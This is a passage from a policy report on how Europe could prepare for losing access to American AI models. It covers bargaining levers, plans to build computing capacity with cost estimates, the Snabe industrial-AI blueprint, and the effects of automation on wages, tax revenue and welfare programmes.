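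Developers may also stop releasing new open-weight models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. According to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, von der Leyen said at a summit in Paris in December 2026 that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year. Governments can prepare for this by storing each strong open-weight release, testing it, and keeping the approved version ready for use. The archive would lose value each month that no new model arrived, but it would always keep some.

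### What Europe could bargain with

These measures soften a cut-off. Bargaining power might prevent one, or end it sooner.

**ASML's machines** are the best-known source of leverage. The think tank ECFR's *Back to the future* proposed in 2025 that the EU use its lead in lithography to secure an uninterrupted supply of AI chips, and in return continue to restrict exports of the technology to China. This has the merit of offering Washington something it wants. A threat to withhold the machines is a different matter, and it has several weaknesses:

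- The main buyers are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so the first blow would fall on countries that Europe needs as partners.
- Machines already in the factories would keep working for some time. The effect would be quick only if ASML also stopped maintenance and spare parts.
- Fewer advanced chips would be available to Europe too.
- The machines contain American technology, including a light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in California, so Washington could stop production in turn.
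- The Dutch government grants the export licences, which means the EU could not act without it.

**The single market** gives the EU leverage over American technology companies because they earn a large part of their revenue there. But if the EU lost access to one American AI model and banned others in response, it would hurt the users it wanted to protect. It would do better to target services that Europeans can replace more easily, or to exclude American bidders from public contracts. Dada adds that this leverage will shrink if Europe's economy continues to fall behind, so her proposals include labour-market reform.

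**The Anti-Coercion Instrument**, an EU law in force since the end of 2023, applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or a member state. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and other restrictions. The member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place, so no single government has a veto. The June order would probably not have qualified, because the US government demanded nothing from Europe and treated all foreigners alike. The process is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and the member states about two more to decide, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. The law is better suited to a case in which the US government threatens to withhold AI unless the EU drops one of its digital laws.

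Dada proposes **a coalition of middle powers**, each with its own source of leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan builds much of the other equipment for chip factories. Canada, France and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and experience in AI security. She argues that a single source of leverage can lose its value when the technology changes, but that together these countries could negotiate for access from a stronger position. Her co-authors include writers of *Europe 2031* and of the RAND Europe study, so her proposal extends the same group's case and is not independent support for it.

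Members of Dada's coalition would pool what they supply, and they could also buy frontier AI together. If they signed a joint contract that let all of them suspend payment when one lost access, the supplier would lose several markets at once if a member were cut off. After the June order, other experts suggested that the EU share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

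The coalition would be difficult to maintain because each member can hope for a better deal alone. Britain sought an exemption for itself in June. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American troops, and the United States could offer any of them restored access in exchange for leaving the group. The members would have to agree on their response before a crisis, and probably start with modest steps, such as shared model tests and common contract terms.

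### Whether pressure would pay

The best precedent for pressure comes from China. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that American industry cannot easily get elsewhere. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended the new controls and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A country that controls a bottleneck can evidently change American policy on technology. Supporters can add that a threat both sides believe never has to be carried out, and that the dependence runs both ways. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, von der Leyen told the G7 summit in June that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems.

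Europe, however, unlike China, relies on the United States for its defence. It also buys most of its AI chips and much of its cloud computing there. If the dispute widened, Washington could restrict far more than two AI models. The June episode does not show that pressure works, either. The US government withdrew the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made its promises. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, also attributes the decision to the company's commitments. ENISA gained access later, through talks.

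A simple calculation shows when a threat is worth the risk. Suppose that it either works, and restores access worth B, or fails and brings retaliation that costs C. On average it pays only if

- Chance of success > C ÷ (B + C)

The figures in this example are invented. If a short cut-off of one model would cost Europe €5 billion and retaliation would cost it €20 billion, a threat to retaliate is worth making only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. If a long cut-off from all American models would cost €60 billion and retaliation still costs €20 billion, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Every fallback that Europe prepares lowers the cost of a cut-off, so Europe would need to threaten retaliation less often. Fallbacks may also make its threats more believable, because Europe could hold out for longer.

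The formula leaves out the damage to NATO, which nobody can quantify, and the harm to the EU if it made a threat, Washington defied it, and the EU didn't follow through. Both are reasons to use ASML as leverage only as a last resort. Under such a plan, the EU would respond to a cut-off like the one in June with diplomacy and a change of supplier. It would prepare countermeasures only if, for example, several American suppliers had stopped serving Europe for more than 30 days. National leaders would have agreed beforehand on which countermeasures to use first.

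## Building computing capacity and AI models in Europe

A stored open-weight model is a fallback only if Europe has enough computers to run it. Most of the world's AI computers are in the United States. Building more in Europe would probably be the most expensive part of a preparedness plan, and governments would have to commit much of the money before they know how AI will develop.

### What a data centre for advanced AI needs

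An AI data centre needs a permit, a grid connection, a large and steady power supply, tens of thousands of specialised chips, engineers to run them, and billions of euros before it earns any revenue. The best site depends on what the data centre is for. Training a frontier model means running a huge number of linked chips for months, so a company can do it wherever power is cheap. Running a finished model takes less power per site, but the cost grows with use. Robots and vehicles may also need the computers nearby, because delays of milliseconds can matter.

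In Europe the scarcest of these inputs is probably a grid connection with a matching permit. Approval of a new data centre takes about 48 months on average, according to Negele and colleagues, so a company that applied in December 2026 could expect an answer in December 2030. Authorities in Dublin have halted new data centres until 2028, according to ECFR. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) counts about 800 planned data centres in Europe. Many will never open, but the number suggests that money for buildings is not the main obstacle. Buyers can also get chips much faster than a grid connection, as long as the US government allows the sale.

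Companies that develop models face different shortages: they lack skilled people and investors who will risk large sums for years. Pension funds often make such investments in America, but they are small in Europe. In 2022 pension assets were 32 per cent of GDP in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. The EU has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, and in 2022 only about 8 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe.

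### How far behind Europe is

Most of the figures Negele and colleagues used cover 2024 or earlier. Newer figures come from Jim Hagemann Snabe's November 2026 blueprint for industrial AI, which Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* summarises.

| Indicator | Negele and colleagues (2025) | Snabe's blueprint (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's share of world AI compute | Nearly 5 per cent | Less than 5 per cent |
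| Notable new AI models | 2024: Europe 3, China 15, US 40 | 2025: Europe 2, China 35, US 59 |
| Share of world AI funding | 6 per cent of start-up funding (first half of 2024) | 5–6 per cent of private investment (previous year) |
| Firms that use AI | 13.5 per cent (2024) | About 20 per cent |

The compute share is the least certain of these numbers. The data behind the 2025 figure cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represent government machines. Since many of Europe's largest machines are public, its true share may be lower. According to Snabe, two American sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts (GW) will have more AI capacity than the whole of Europe by the end of 2026.

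The latest estimate of Europe's lag behind the leading models, from 2025, is six to twelve months, and the count of notable models gives no sign that Europe is catching up. The best comparison of electricity prices dates from 2023, when European industry paid 158 per cent more than American industry. The price gap may have widened since, because a conflict between the United States and Iran caused European energy prices to surge this year, according to The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026).

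### What the EU has announced

The EU's plans for computing capacity have grown faster than its data centres. In April 2025 the Commission wanted 13 "AI factories", shared computing centres for researchers and companies, at a cost of €2 billion. It also announced up to five much larger AI Gigafactories, supported by a €20 billion fund. Each would hold more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts. Five such sites would need about 0.75 gigawatts, less than a third of the capacity of the two American sites in Snabe's comparison.

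The €20 billion is part of InvestAI. Little of that programme is new public money, so its headline figure of €200 billion largely reflects hoped-for private investment, and ECFR describes the programme as a €50 billion scheme. In June 2026 the Commission still listed the gigafactories as not yet deployed. It estimated that they, the AI factories and some related programmes would require another €100 billion.

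In *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether these centres will become "cathedrals in the desert", given where the EU puts them, how it equips them and what kind of AI people are likely to run there. The worry is reasonable because European frontier developers earn so little that few could pay to use a gigafactory's full capacity. The EU could reduce this risk by signing up users before it orders the chips.

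The EU has two similarly named programmes for AI models. The Commission wants the Frontier AI Initiative to bring together Europe's leading developers and researchers. The frontier AI grand challenge is part of Apply AI, the EU's strategy for wider use of AI. Apply AI had €1 billion in funding calls by spring 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, but that money also has to serve industry and public administration. By comparison, Negele and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars each by 2027, excluding the cost of data centres.

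**The Cloud and AI Development Act**, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, is meant to increase computing capacity, the scarcest input. It would speed up permits for data centres and make it easier to get land, energy and finance, partly through what H/Advisors (2026), a consultancy, calls Data Centre Acceleration Zones. The Commission wants to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reach 65 GW by about 2036, up from roughly 12 GW in 2025. These figures include data centres that are not used for AI. Member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the Act.

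The Commission estimates that this expansion will cost around €200 billion, most of it to come from private investment. That is less than €4 billion for each of the 53 additional gigawatts, whereas the gigafactories would cost about €27 billion per gigawatt on the assumptions above. The Commission's estimate therefore probably covers buildings, power and cooling, but few of the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre.

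Opposition to the Act comes mainly from people worried about energy. Data centres in 32 European countries use about 77 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, according to Schmidt and Joyner's investigation. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea provoca în Europa o poluare* reports that this would rise to 733 TWh, more than Germany uses, if companies built everything they have announced and ran it at full capacity. That is an upper limit, and the investigators think companies are unlikely to complete every project.

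Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Big tech/big threat* (2026) estimates that the EU's goal of tripling data centre capacity would add €73.6 billion in spending on grids and gas between 2027 and 2032, according to Diário de Notícias' *Expansão dos centros de dados na UE pode afetar segurança energética*. Its estimate of gas imports and emissions assumes that gas meets half of the new demand. In that case, 61 per cent of the additional liquefied gas would come from the United States, so reducing Europe's dependence on American computing would increase its dependence on American gas. The campaign group wants a moratorium on new data centres for large technology companies.

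It also puts current consumption at 119 TWh, about 50% more than Schmidt and Joyner do. Public data could settle such disagreements, but Microsoft, Amazon and others persuaded the Commission to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. A government can hardly plan its grid without those figures, and publishing them would cost almost nothing.

### The Snabe blueprint

In June 2026, the Commission appointed Snabe, chairman of the German industrial group Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. His report was due in March 2027, but he published preliminary recommendations four months early because AI was advancing so quickly. He estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up and set a direction if it wants to stay competitive.

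Snabe opposes Europe competing at any price with the most advanced American and Chinese models. He argues that industrial applications are worth more, cost less and depend on data that only manufacturers have, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, which summarises his interview with the Financial Times. Six of his ten initiatives concern sectors of the economy, and the other four concern the underlying technology. The descriptions below draw mainly on Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*.

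| Initiative | What Snabe wants by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Health | AI that helps doctors with prevention and personalised treatment |
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles, connected logistics, secure digital systems for rail and aviation |
| Advanced manufacturing | European industrial models and AI agents for design and production, including in smaller firms |
| Agriculture and food | A "co-farmer", an AI system that helps to run the whole farm |
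| Defence and space | AI in military operations, a stronger European space industry |
| Robotics | Europe as a centre for AI that acts in the physical world |
| Models | Models for particular sectors, and "world models" of how physical surroundings behave |
| Governance | Software that lets firms control their AI systems and change suppliers |
| Energy and compute | 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, on clean power |
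| Semiconductors | A European Chip Design House for AI in machines |

Each initiative includes steps for the next twelve months, ranging from partnerships between industries to common rules for self-driving vehicles in all 27 member states. Snabe also names four conditions for success: simpler rules, faster certification of AI systems, targeted public funding, and shared industrial data under standard contracts that specify who may use the resulting models.

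The blueprint describes grants, guarantees and co-investment but gives no sums and announces no funding calls, as the Italian consultant Max Valle points out in his article *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (2026). One possible source of capital is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission had proposed a week earlier, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare*.

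The recommendations do not bind the Commission either. It is consulting the public until 22 January 2027, and in March it will review progress and choose the next steps. By then about four of Snabe's 12 to 18 months will have passed. His mandate as an unpaid adviser ends on 31 March, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, so someone else will have to push the plan through. The Commission could usefully name an owner for each of the ten initiatives at the March review.

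*EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that critics dismissed the post as public relations before Snabe's appointment. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest. The Commission says it checked for conflicts beforehand, and Snabe has suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai. However, Siemens sells industrial software and automation, and would gain if Europe spent heavily on both. Snabe's case for industrial AI may still be right, but the Commission should have people without such ties examine it.

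### What a 15 per cent share would take

Mesazhi's *Evropa ka 12-18 muaj kohë për mbetur në garë* calls the compute target modest, since the United States has up to 75 per cent of the world total. It looks far less modest in gigawatts, because other countries are building too. A rough estimate needs five assumptions:

1. AI data centres outside Europe will have 65 GW in 2027. Negele and colleagues cite a forecast of 68 GW for the whole world, and this leaves about 3 GW for Europe.
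2. After 2027, capacity elsewhere stays flat, grows by 25 per cent a year or grows by 50 per cent a year.
3. Europe starts with 2.4 GW, the upper limit that Snabe's comparison implies, and the target counts every AI data centre on European soil, whoever owns it.
4. European chips do as much work per watt as those elsewhere.
5. A gigawatt costs €25–45 billion with chips. The lower figure is close to the cost of the planned gigafactories, and the upper one allows for more expensive chips.

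New European data centres also add to the world total, so Europe needs more than 15 per cent of today's forecast:

- Capacity Europe needs = capacity in the rest of the world × 0.15 ÷ 0.85

| Growth elsewhere after 2027 | Rest of the world in 2030 | Europe needs | New capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 GW | 11 GW | 9 GW | €230–410 billion |
| 25 per cent a year | 127 GW | 22 GW | 20 GW | €500–900 billion |
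| 50 per cent a year | 219 GW | 39 GW | 36 GW | €0.9–1.6 trillion |

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* calls for €1.6 trillion, the top of this range, to reach the same target. The Commission expects the total capacity of European data centres to grow by 16 GW between 2025 and 2030, but in the middle case AI alone would need 20 GW. Running at 80 per cent of capacity, the AI data centres would use about 157 TWh of electricity a year, two-thirds of what Spain consumes.

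Even to keep a 5 per cent share of AI compute, Europe would need almost 7 GW in the middle case, nearly three times what it has now. The EU's plan to triple its data centres could therefore leave its share about the same.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost a European data centre more than expensive electricity does. If an American operator pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a European one pays about 18 cents, which adds roughly €770 million a year to the electricity bill for each gigawatt. But if chips and networking make up 60 per cent of the construction cost and last five years, a gigawatt of finished equipment without power loses €3–5 billion in value every year. Faster connections would therefore help more than cheaper power, and they would cost the taxpayer less.

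Because approvals take four years, Europe can hardly meet the 15 per cent target by 2030 except by building at sites that already have a permit or are close to getting one. A plan should treat 15 per cent as an ambition for the 2030s and set yearly targets for connected power, which governments can influence directly.

### Four strategies

**A European frontier developer** would offer the best protection against a cut-off like the one in June, and its profits and expertise would stay in Europe. But it would be very hard to build. The cost of the largest training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if one costs $1 billion in 2027, it would cost about $14 billion in 2030. The leading companies increasingly use their own models to speed up their research, so a newcomer would be chasing rivals that are getting faster. Europe might find it easier than before to attract researchers. In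 a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, 75 per cent of the American scientists who responded were thinking of moving abroad, though far fewer may actually take jobs in Europe.

**A "CERN for AI"** would share the burden in the same way as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Unlike a gigafactory, which provides computing capacity for others, it would also employ the researchers and decide what they work on. It could bring together talent now spread over many small centres (only three EU cities rank among the world's top 25 for AI) and do safety research that companies neglect.

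CERN can publish its results without harming anyone, but if an AI laboratory published a frontier model, attackers and competitors could use it too. If the laboratory kept the model secret, its members would have to agree on who may use it and for what. A one-gigawatt laboratory would also cost €25–45 billion on the assumptions above, more than the whole gigafactory fund. A much smaller one could still do good safety research on open-weight models, but it would do little for Europe's independence.

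**Hosting foreign companies** is the quickest way to get capacity, because they pay for it. In 2025 the large American cloud companies announced almost €300 billion of investment in AI data centres. Europe would gain tax revenue and some bargaining power, but the owners could still cut off European users if the US government ordered it. Hosting would also be the easiest way to reach 15 per cent, so governments that care about independence should count European-controlled capacity separately.

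Host governments can at least set conditions, such as reserving part of the capacity for hospitals and utilities in an emergency. The EU's record of setting such conditions is mixed. In June 2026 its energy commissioner insisted that data centre operators support clean power and recycle waste heat (Stan, *EU tells Big Tech*, 2026). By late November a leaked draft showed that the EU would not impose new green commitments on them (Euronews, *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments*, 2026).

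**Specialising in industrial use**, which Snabe favours, needs the least capital. Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge (2026), in *Europe’s second chance on AI*, expect the next wave of AI to be built into machinery, which would suit Europe. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* points to models that learn from tables of figures, such as factory records, and are easier to audit. History also supports this approach, because the countries that used earlier general-purpose technologies most widely often gained more than those that invented them.

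But the EU's strategies of 2020 and 2021 also counted on Europe's industrial data, and Negele and colleagues found that the data remained fragmented and largely unused. Snabe's standard contracts might change that if companies see a reason to share. A harder problem is that industrial specialisation would help Europe least if AGI arrived, which is what the plan is meant to prepare for. A system that matches humans at most cognitive work might design a turbine better than a specialised European model could. European firms would still own their factories and data, but they would probably be renting the AI from other companies.

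| Strategy | If AI progress stalls | If AGI arrives early |
|---|---|---|
| European frontier developer | Catching up gets easier, but profits may be thin | Best protection, if its models are close to the frontier |
| CERN for AI | A good research institute with too many computers | Shared access for members, if it is large enough in time |
| Hosting foreign companies | Foreign investors bear most of the losses | Plenty of capacity, under foreign control |
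| Industrial use | Europe's strengths count most | General models may overtake specialised ones |

Governments can combine these strategies. Hosting and industrial use make sense in both futures, and neither requires hundreds of billions in public money. A frontier developer or a full-scale CERN for AI is more like very expensive insurance. Governments could start with a research team and a reserved site, and fund large-scale training only if the team's first models come close to the best open-weight models.

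### Which investments would keep their value

Moffat (2026) notes in *The industrial world is running AI on the wrong clock* that a power plant runs for about 40 years and a grid for 50. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. If they last five years, the 20 GW of new capacity in the middle case would need €60–110 billion of replacements every year. A 15 per cent share is therefore a permanent expense, and Europe's share would soon fall if it paid only once.

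Data centres can also become outdated. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given task, which could leave data centres half empty, though cheaper AI may also attract enough new users to fill them. A shift from training models to running them could leave a huge site far from any city with little use. Chip factories face a similar risk. The EU's planned Chips Act 2.0 includes a €30 billion plant for AI chips, according to TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). It would use a 3-nanometre process, which the Taiwanese company TSMC has had in mass production since late 2022. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* argues that the EU cannot reach its older goal of making 20 per cent of the world's chips, and should instead strengthen the parts of the supply chain that others already depend on.

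These are reasons to spend first on what lasts. Grid connections, substations and clean power will stay useful even if AI proves less useful than expected, because factories, heat pumps and electric cars need them too. Permits cost little, so little is lost if they go unused. Governments can then buy chips in yearly batches, getting more computing power for the same money each time. But chips may be unavailable in a crisis, so Europe should own enough from the start to run its essential services on stored open-weight models. Each further batch should depend on how fully users have booked the last one.

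## Protecting jobs, tax revenue and the welfare state

AI systems could take over work that millions of people now do, while the data centres that run them employ few people. Europe could grow richer and still struggle to pay for its hospitals and pensions, because its governments get about half of their tax revenue from work. A preparedness plan has to set out what people would live on if they lost their jobs, and where governments would find money if wages became a smaller share of the economy.

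### How the economy can grow while wages lag behind

Suppose an insurer pays its claims clerks €5 million a year, then switches to an AI system that does the same work for €4 million. If the clerks find other jobs, the economy's output rises by whatever they produce there. But the €4 million now goes to the owners of the AI system and its computers, and the insurer's shareholders or customers keep the remaining €1 million. Economists divide national income into the wage share, which people earn by working, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other assets. Automation of this kind moves income from wages to capital.

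Whether pay also falls in absolute terms depends largely on investment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an EU economy in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5 per cent in public services. If investors supply all the capital that firms want at today's rate of return, output grows by 12 per cent and wages by 2.8 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the extra income goes to capital owners. If the stock of machines and computers cannot grow, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent. The second case is closer to the first years after a sudden leap in AI, before new data centres and factories are ready, so pay could drop before it recovers.

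AGI would affect far more than 5 tasks in 100. Negele and colleagues describe a scenario in which machines replace people at most tasks, wages collapse and returns to capital surge. Workers would then lose bargaining power as well as income, and the few who own the AI could gain lasting political influence.

### How much growth, and how many jobs

Acemoglu expects AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, whereas growth of more than 10 per cent a year would make the economy at least 2.6 times as large in that time.

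The two sides make different assumptions about how much work AI will change. According to Bastani and colleagues, Acemoglu estimates that AI cuts labour costs by an average of about 27 per cent in the tasks it affects. Dividing his growth figures by that percentage suggests, very roughly, that AI would change only 4 to 6 per cent of the economy's work within the decade. The high forecasts assume that machines can replace people at everything and that automated research keeps raising productivity.

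Even if AI could do far more than Acemoglu expects, the tasks it cannot do might slow growth. For example, it might design a drug in a day, but trial patients would still have to take the drug for a year. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have argued that essential sectors that are hard to automate could limit growth in this way. AGI as defined here covers cognitive work, so it would overturn the assumption that AI changes only a small part of the economy, but many physical bottlenecks would remain. Growth would probably be well above Acemoglu's estimate without necessarily reaching 10 per cent a year. A finance ministry should test its budget against both Acemoglu's estimate and 10 per cent growth.

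American research on AI and jobs has produced mixed results, according to the review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent, relative to other workers, after the release of ChatGPT. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement. Chandar had earlier compared more and less exposed occupations in a large household survey and found no systematic difference in employment. Both results can be true if AI mainly reduces employment among people starting their careers. Reduced hiring is a likely mechanism. Using company data, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopt AI employ fewer junior staff, mainly because they hire fewer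 rather than dismiss more.

European tax data show no shrinking wage bill up to 2024. Revenue from labour taxes, including social contributions, grew by 6.6 per cent that year because of rising salaries and a strong labour market, according to the European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026). But these figures could hide an early decline, because most member states count tax on pensions and unemployment benefits as a labour tax, according to the Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026). Labour tax revenue can therefore hold up for a while even as work disappears, so finance ministries should track the tax on wages separately.

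### Why tax revenue could fall behind

A simple formula shows what a shift from wages to capital does to the budget:

- Revenue as a share of output = (labour tax rate × wage share) + (capital tax rate × capital share)

If a state taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and wages make up 60 per cent of output, it collects 24 per cent of output from wages and 8 per cent from capital, or 32 per cent in all. If the wage share falls to 40 per cent, it collects 16 per cent from wages and 12 per cent from capital, or 28 per cent in all. Output then has to grow by about 14 per cent (32 ÷ 28) to restore the original revenue. If companies book half of the extra capital income abroad, where the state cannot tax it, revenue falls to 26 per cent of output and the growth needed rises to about 23 per cent.

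The EU's actual tax rates lead to almost the same result. Bastani and colleagues calculate that in 2023 EU countries taxed labour at an average of 37 per cent and capital at 19.6 per cent, and that employees' pay made up 51.9 per cent of output. This wage share is lower than in the example partly because Bastani and colleagues count self-employed income as capital income.

| | Example | EU average rates, 2023 |
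|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the start | 32% of output | 28.6% of output |
| Revenue after the wage share falls by 20 points | 28% | 25.2% |
| Growth needed to make up for it | 14% | 14% |
| Revenue if half the extra capital income is also booked abroad | 26% | 23.2% |
| Growth needed to make up for it | 23% | 23% |

A fall of 20 points would be about four times as large as the worldwide fall between 1975 and 2012, when the share of company income that went to workers dropped by about 5 points.

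The formula leaves out taxes on consumption, which depend on how much people spend. In 2024 EU countries collected €7.1 trillion in taxes, or 39.4 per cent of GDP. Taxes on labour made up 51.5 per cent of this, taxes on consumption 26.8 per cent and taxes on capital 21.6 per cent. Taxes on company profits, which many people would expect to fill the gap, are only part of the capital taxes and bring in about 3.3 per cent of GDP, compared with about 20 per cent for labour taxes.

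### What happens to public spending

Collecting the same amount of tax as before would not be enough if people expected better services as the country grew richer. Schools and hospitals also rely on staff more than most businesses do, so their costs rise when wages go up across the economy. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

Bastani and colleagues add this spending to their model. In the scenario with 12 per cent growth, the deficit widens by 0.87 per cent of output if public services grow as much as people would want. Nearly all of the increase comes from the shift towards lightly taxed capital, and very little from the cost disease. If governments freeze services at today's level, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 per cent of output, but schools and hospitals do not grow while private consumption grows by 17 per cent. Governments could also let services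 grow by 7.3 per cent, rather than the 11.3 per cent people would want, without changing the deficit.

Replacing public employees with machines more quickly makes services cheaper, but it also moves more income from wages to capital, and in most EU countries the lost tax outweighs the saving. AI that helps a teacher prepare lessons or a doctor reach a diagnosis is better for the budget, because the state gets more from its staff and keeps taxing their pay.

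The effect on the deficit also depends heavily on who owns the added capital and where they pay tax on it. If foreign investors own all of it and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit widens by 2.9 per cent of output. If they pay tax where firms use the capital, it widens by 0.8 per cent. This matters a great deal for Europe because its firms already buy most of their advanced AI from American companies.

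The effect also varies between member states. In the main scenario the deficit widens by 1.43 per cent of output in Slovakia, which taxes labour far more heavily than capital, and by 0.41 per cent in Luxembourg, where the two rates are much closer.

Savings on pensions and other cash benefits could more than cover the shortfall if governments let these benefits grow more slowly than the economy. In the same scenario, spending on them falls by about 2 per cent of output if they rise only in line with prices, and by about 1.5 per cent if they follow wages. Pensioners would be no poorer than today, but they would get little of the growth. Whether AI strains the welfare state therefore depends partly on how governments choose to share the gains.

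These results all assume that everyone who loses a job finds another. If someone does not, the state loses tax revenue and also pays benefits. Suppose a worker costs an employer €50,000 a year, of which the state receives 37 per cent, or €18,500. If she loses her job and draws €20,000 a year in benefits, the budget is €38,500 worse off. For five million such workers, that would come to about €190 billion a year, or 1.1 per cent of EU GDP, more than the shortfall in the main scenario.

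### Help for people who lose work

National governments control most of the measures that could help. The table lists who would have to act on each measure and roughly how soon it could start.

| Measure | Who can enact it | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | National governments, if necessary with EU loans | Weeks, where a scheme exists |
| Retraining | National and regional governments, employers | Months, with results after a year or more |
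| Danish-style flexicurity | National parliaments, usually after talks with unions and employers | Several years |
| Wage insurance | National parliaments | About a year |
| Higher capital or consumption taxes | National parliaments, though common EU tax rules need every government's consent | The next tax year, or several years for EU rules |
| Levy on AI services | National parliaments, with the same condition for an EU levy | One to two years |
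| Public equity stakes | National governments, within EU rules on state aid | Months to buy, many years to pay off |
| Direct transfers | National parliaments | Weeks with a working payment system, otherwise a year or more |

In a short-time work scheme, a company cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. European governments used such schemes widely in 2020 and 2021, and the EU lent member states almost €100 billion to help fund them. They worked because customers came back after the lockdowns. If an AI system has permanently taken over the work, the scheme only delays the dismissal and keeps people from looking for other jobs. Governments could limit this support to six months, for instance, and require employers to offer training during the unused hours.

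Retraining has a similar weakness, because nobody knows which jobs will last. A bookkeeper might spend two years learning to program, only to find that AI has automated that job too. Short courses for jobs that already have vacancies are safer, especially in care and the skilled trades. Bastani and colleagues cite research that found less scope for AI to raise efficiency in Sweden's welfare services than in the rest of its economy. But that gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022, so even these jobs may not stay safe.

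Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Suppose a clerk who earned €4,000 a month takes a job at €2,800. If the state pays half the difference for two years, she gets €600 a month, at a total cost of €14,400. Unemployment benefit at 60 per cent of her old pay would cost as much in six months. The insurance gives her a reason to take the new job quickly, and she keeps paying tax. But employers may offer less if they know that the state will top up the wage. The scheme suits a period in which AI destroys some occupations while others still hire, because it does nothing for people who cannot find a job at all. It also does nothing for graduates who have no previous wage to insure, although the American evidence suggests that they are the first to suffer. Subsidies for employers who take on apprentices and graduates would reach them more directly.

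### Looser dismissal rules or stronger protection

Dada wants other European countries to adopt Denmark's "flexicurity" model, which combines easy dismissals with generous support, including up to two years of unemployment benefit. In her view, rigid labour laws slow the spread of new technology, which weakens the economy and eventually the tax base that pays for the welfare state. She expects that companies forced to keep today's jobs would lose out to faster foreign rivals, and the jobs would disappear anyway. The Centre for Future Generations also warns against protecting human jobs to save tax revenue, because this would slow growth and leave Europe more dependent on foreign powers.

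Trade unions see dismissal rules as a source of bargaining power. An employer that has to give notice, consult its staff and pay compensation has a reason to discuss how it introduces AI, and perhaps to retrain its own staff. EU law already requires companies to consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies and to notify the authorities, normally at least 30 days before the dismissals take effect. Unions can also argue that a country could adopt Denmark's loose dismissal rules but fail to provide Danish levels of support. Looser rules cost the treasury nothing and can take effect at once, whereas generous benefits and good training are expensive and easy for a later government to cut.

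The economists Falk and Tsoukalas offer a further argument for making dismissals costly. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that when a company replaces staff with AI, other companies lose those workers as customers. The company that dismisses them does not bear this cost, so it may automate more than is good for the economy as a whole.

The American finding on junior staff weakens both positions. Dismissal rules do not protect young people whom firms never hire, and strict rules may make firms more reluctant to hire them. But if firms adapt to AI mainly by hiring less, dismissal rules are a smaller obstacle to adopting it than Dada suggests. The case for her proposal is strongest when a firm has to reorganise a whole department at once.

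A compromise would be to simplify dismissal procedures but charge employers a fee for each redundancy, which would help pay for benefits and retraining. Governments should introduce the better benefits before simplifying dismissals, or at least in the same law. Even the complete Danish model is limited because it relies on moving people from shrinking companies to growing ones. If AI could do most desk work in both, many people would have no new job to move to, and their benefits would run out after two years.

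### Where the money could come from

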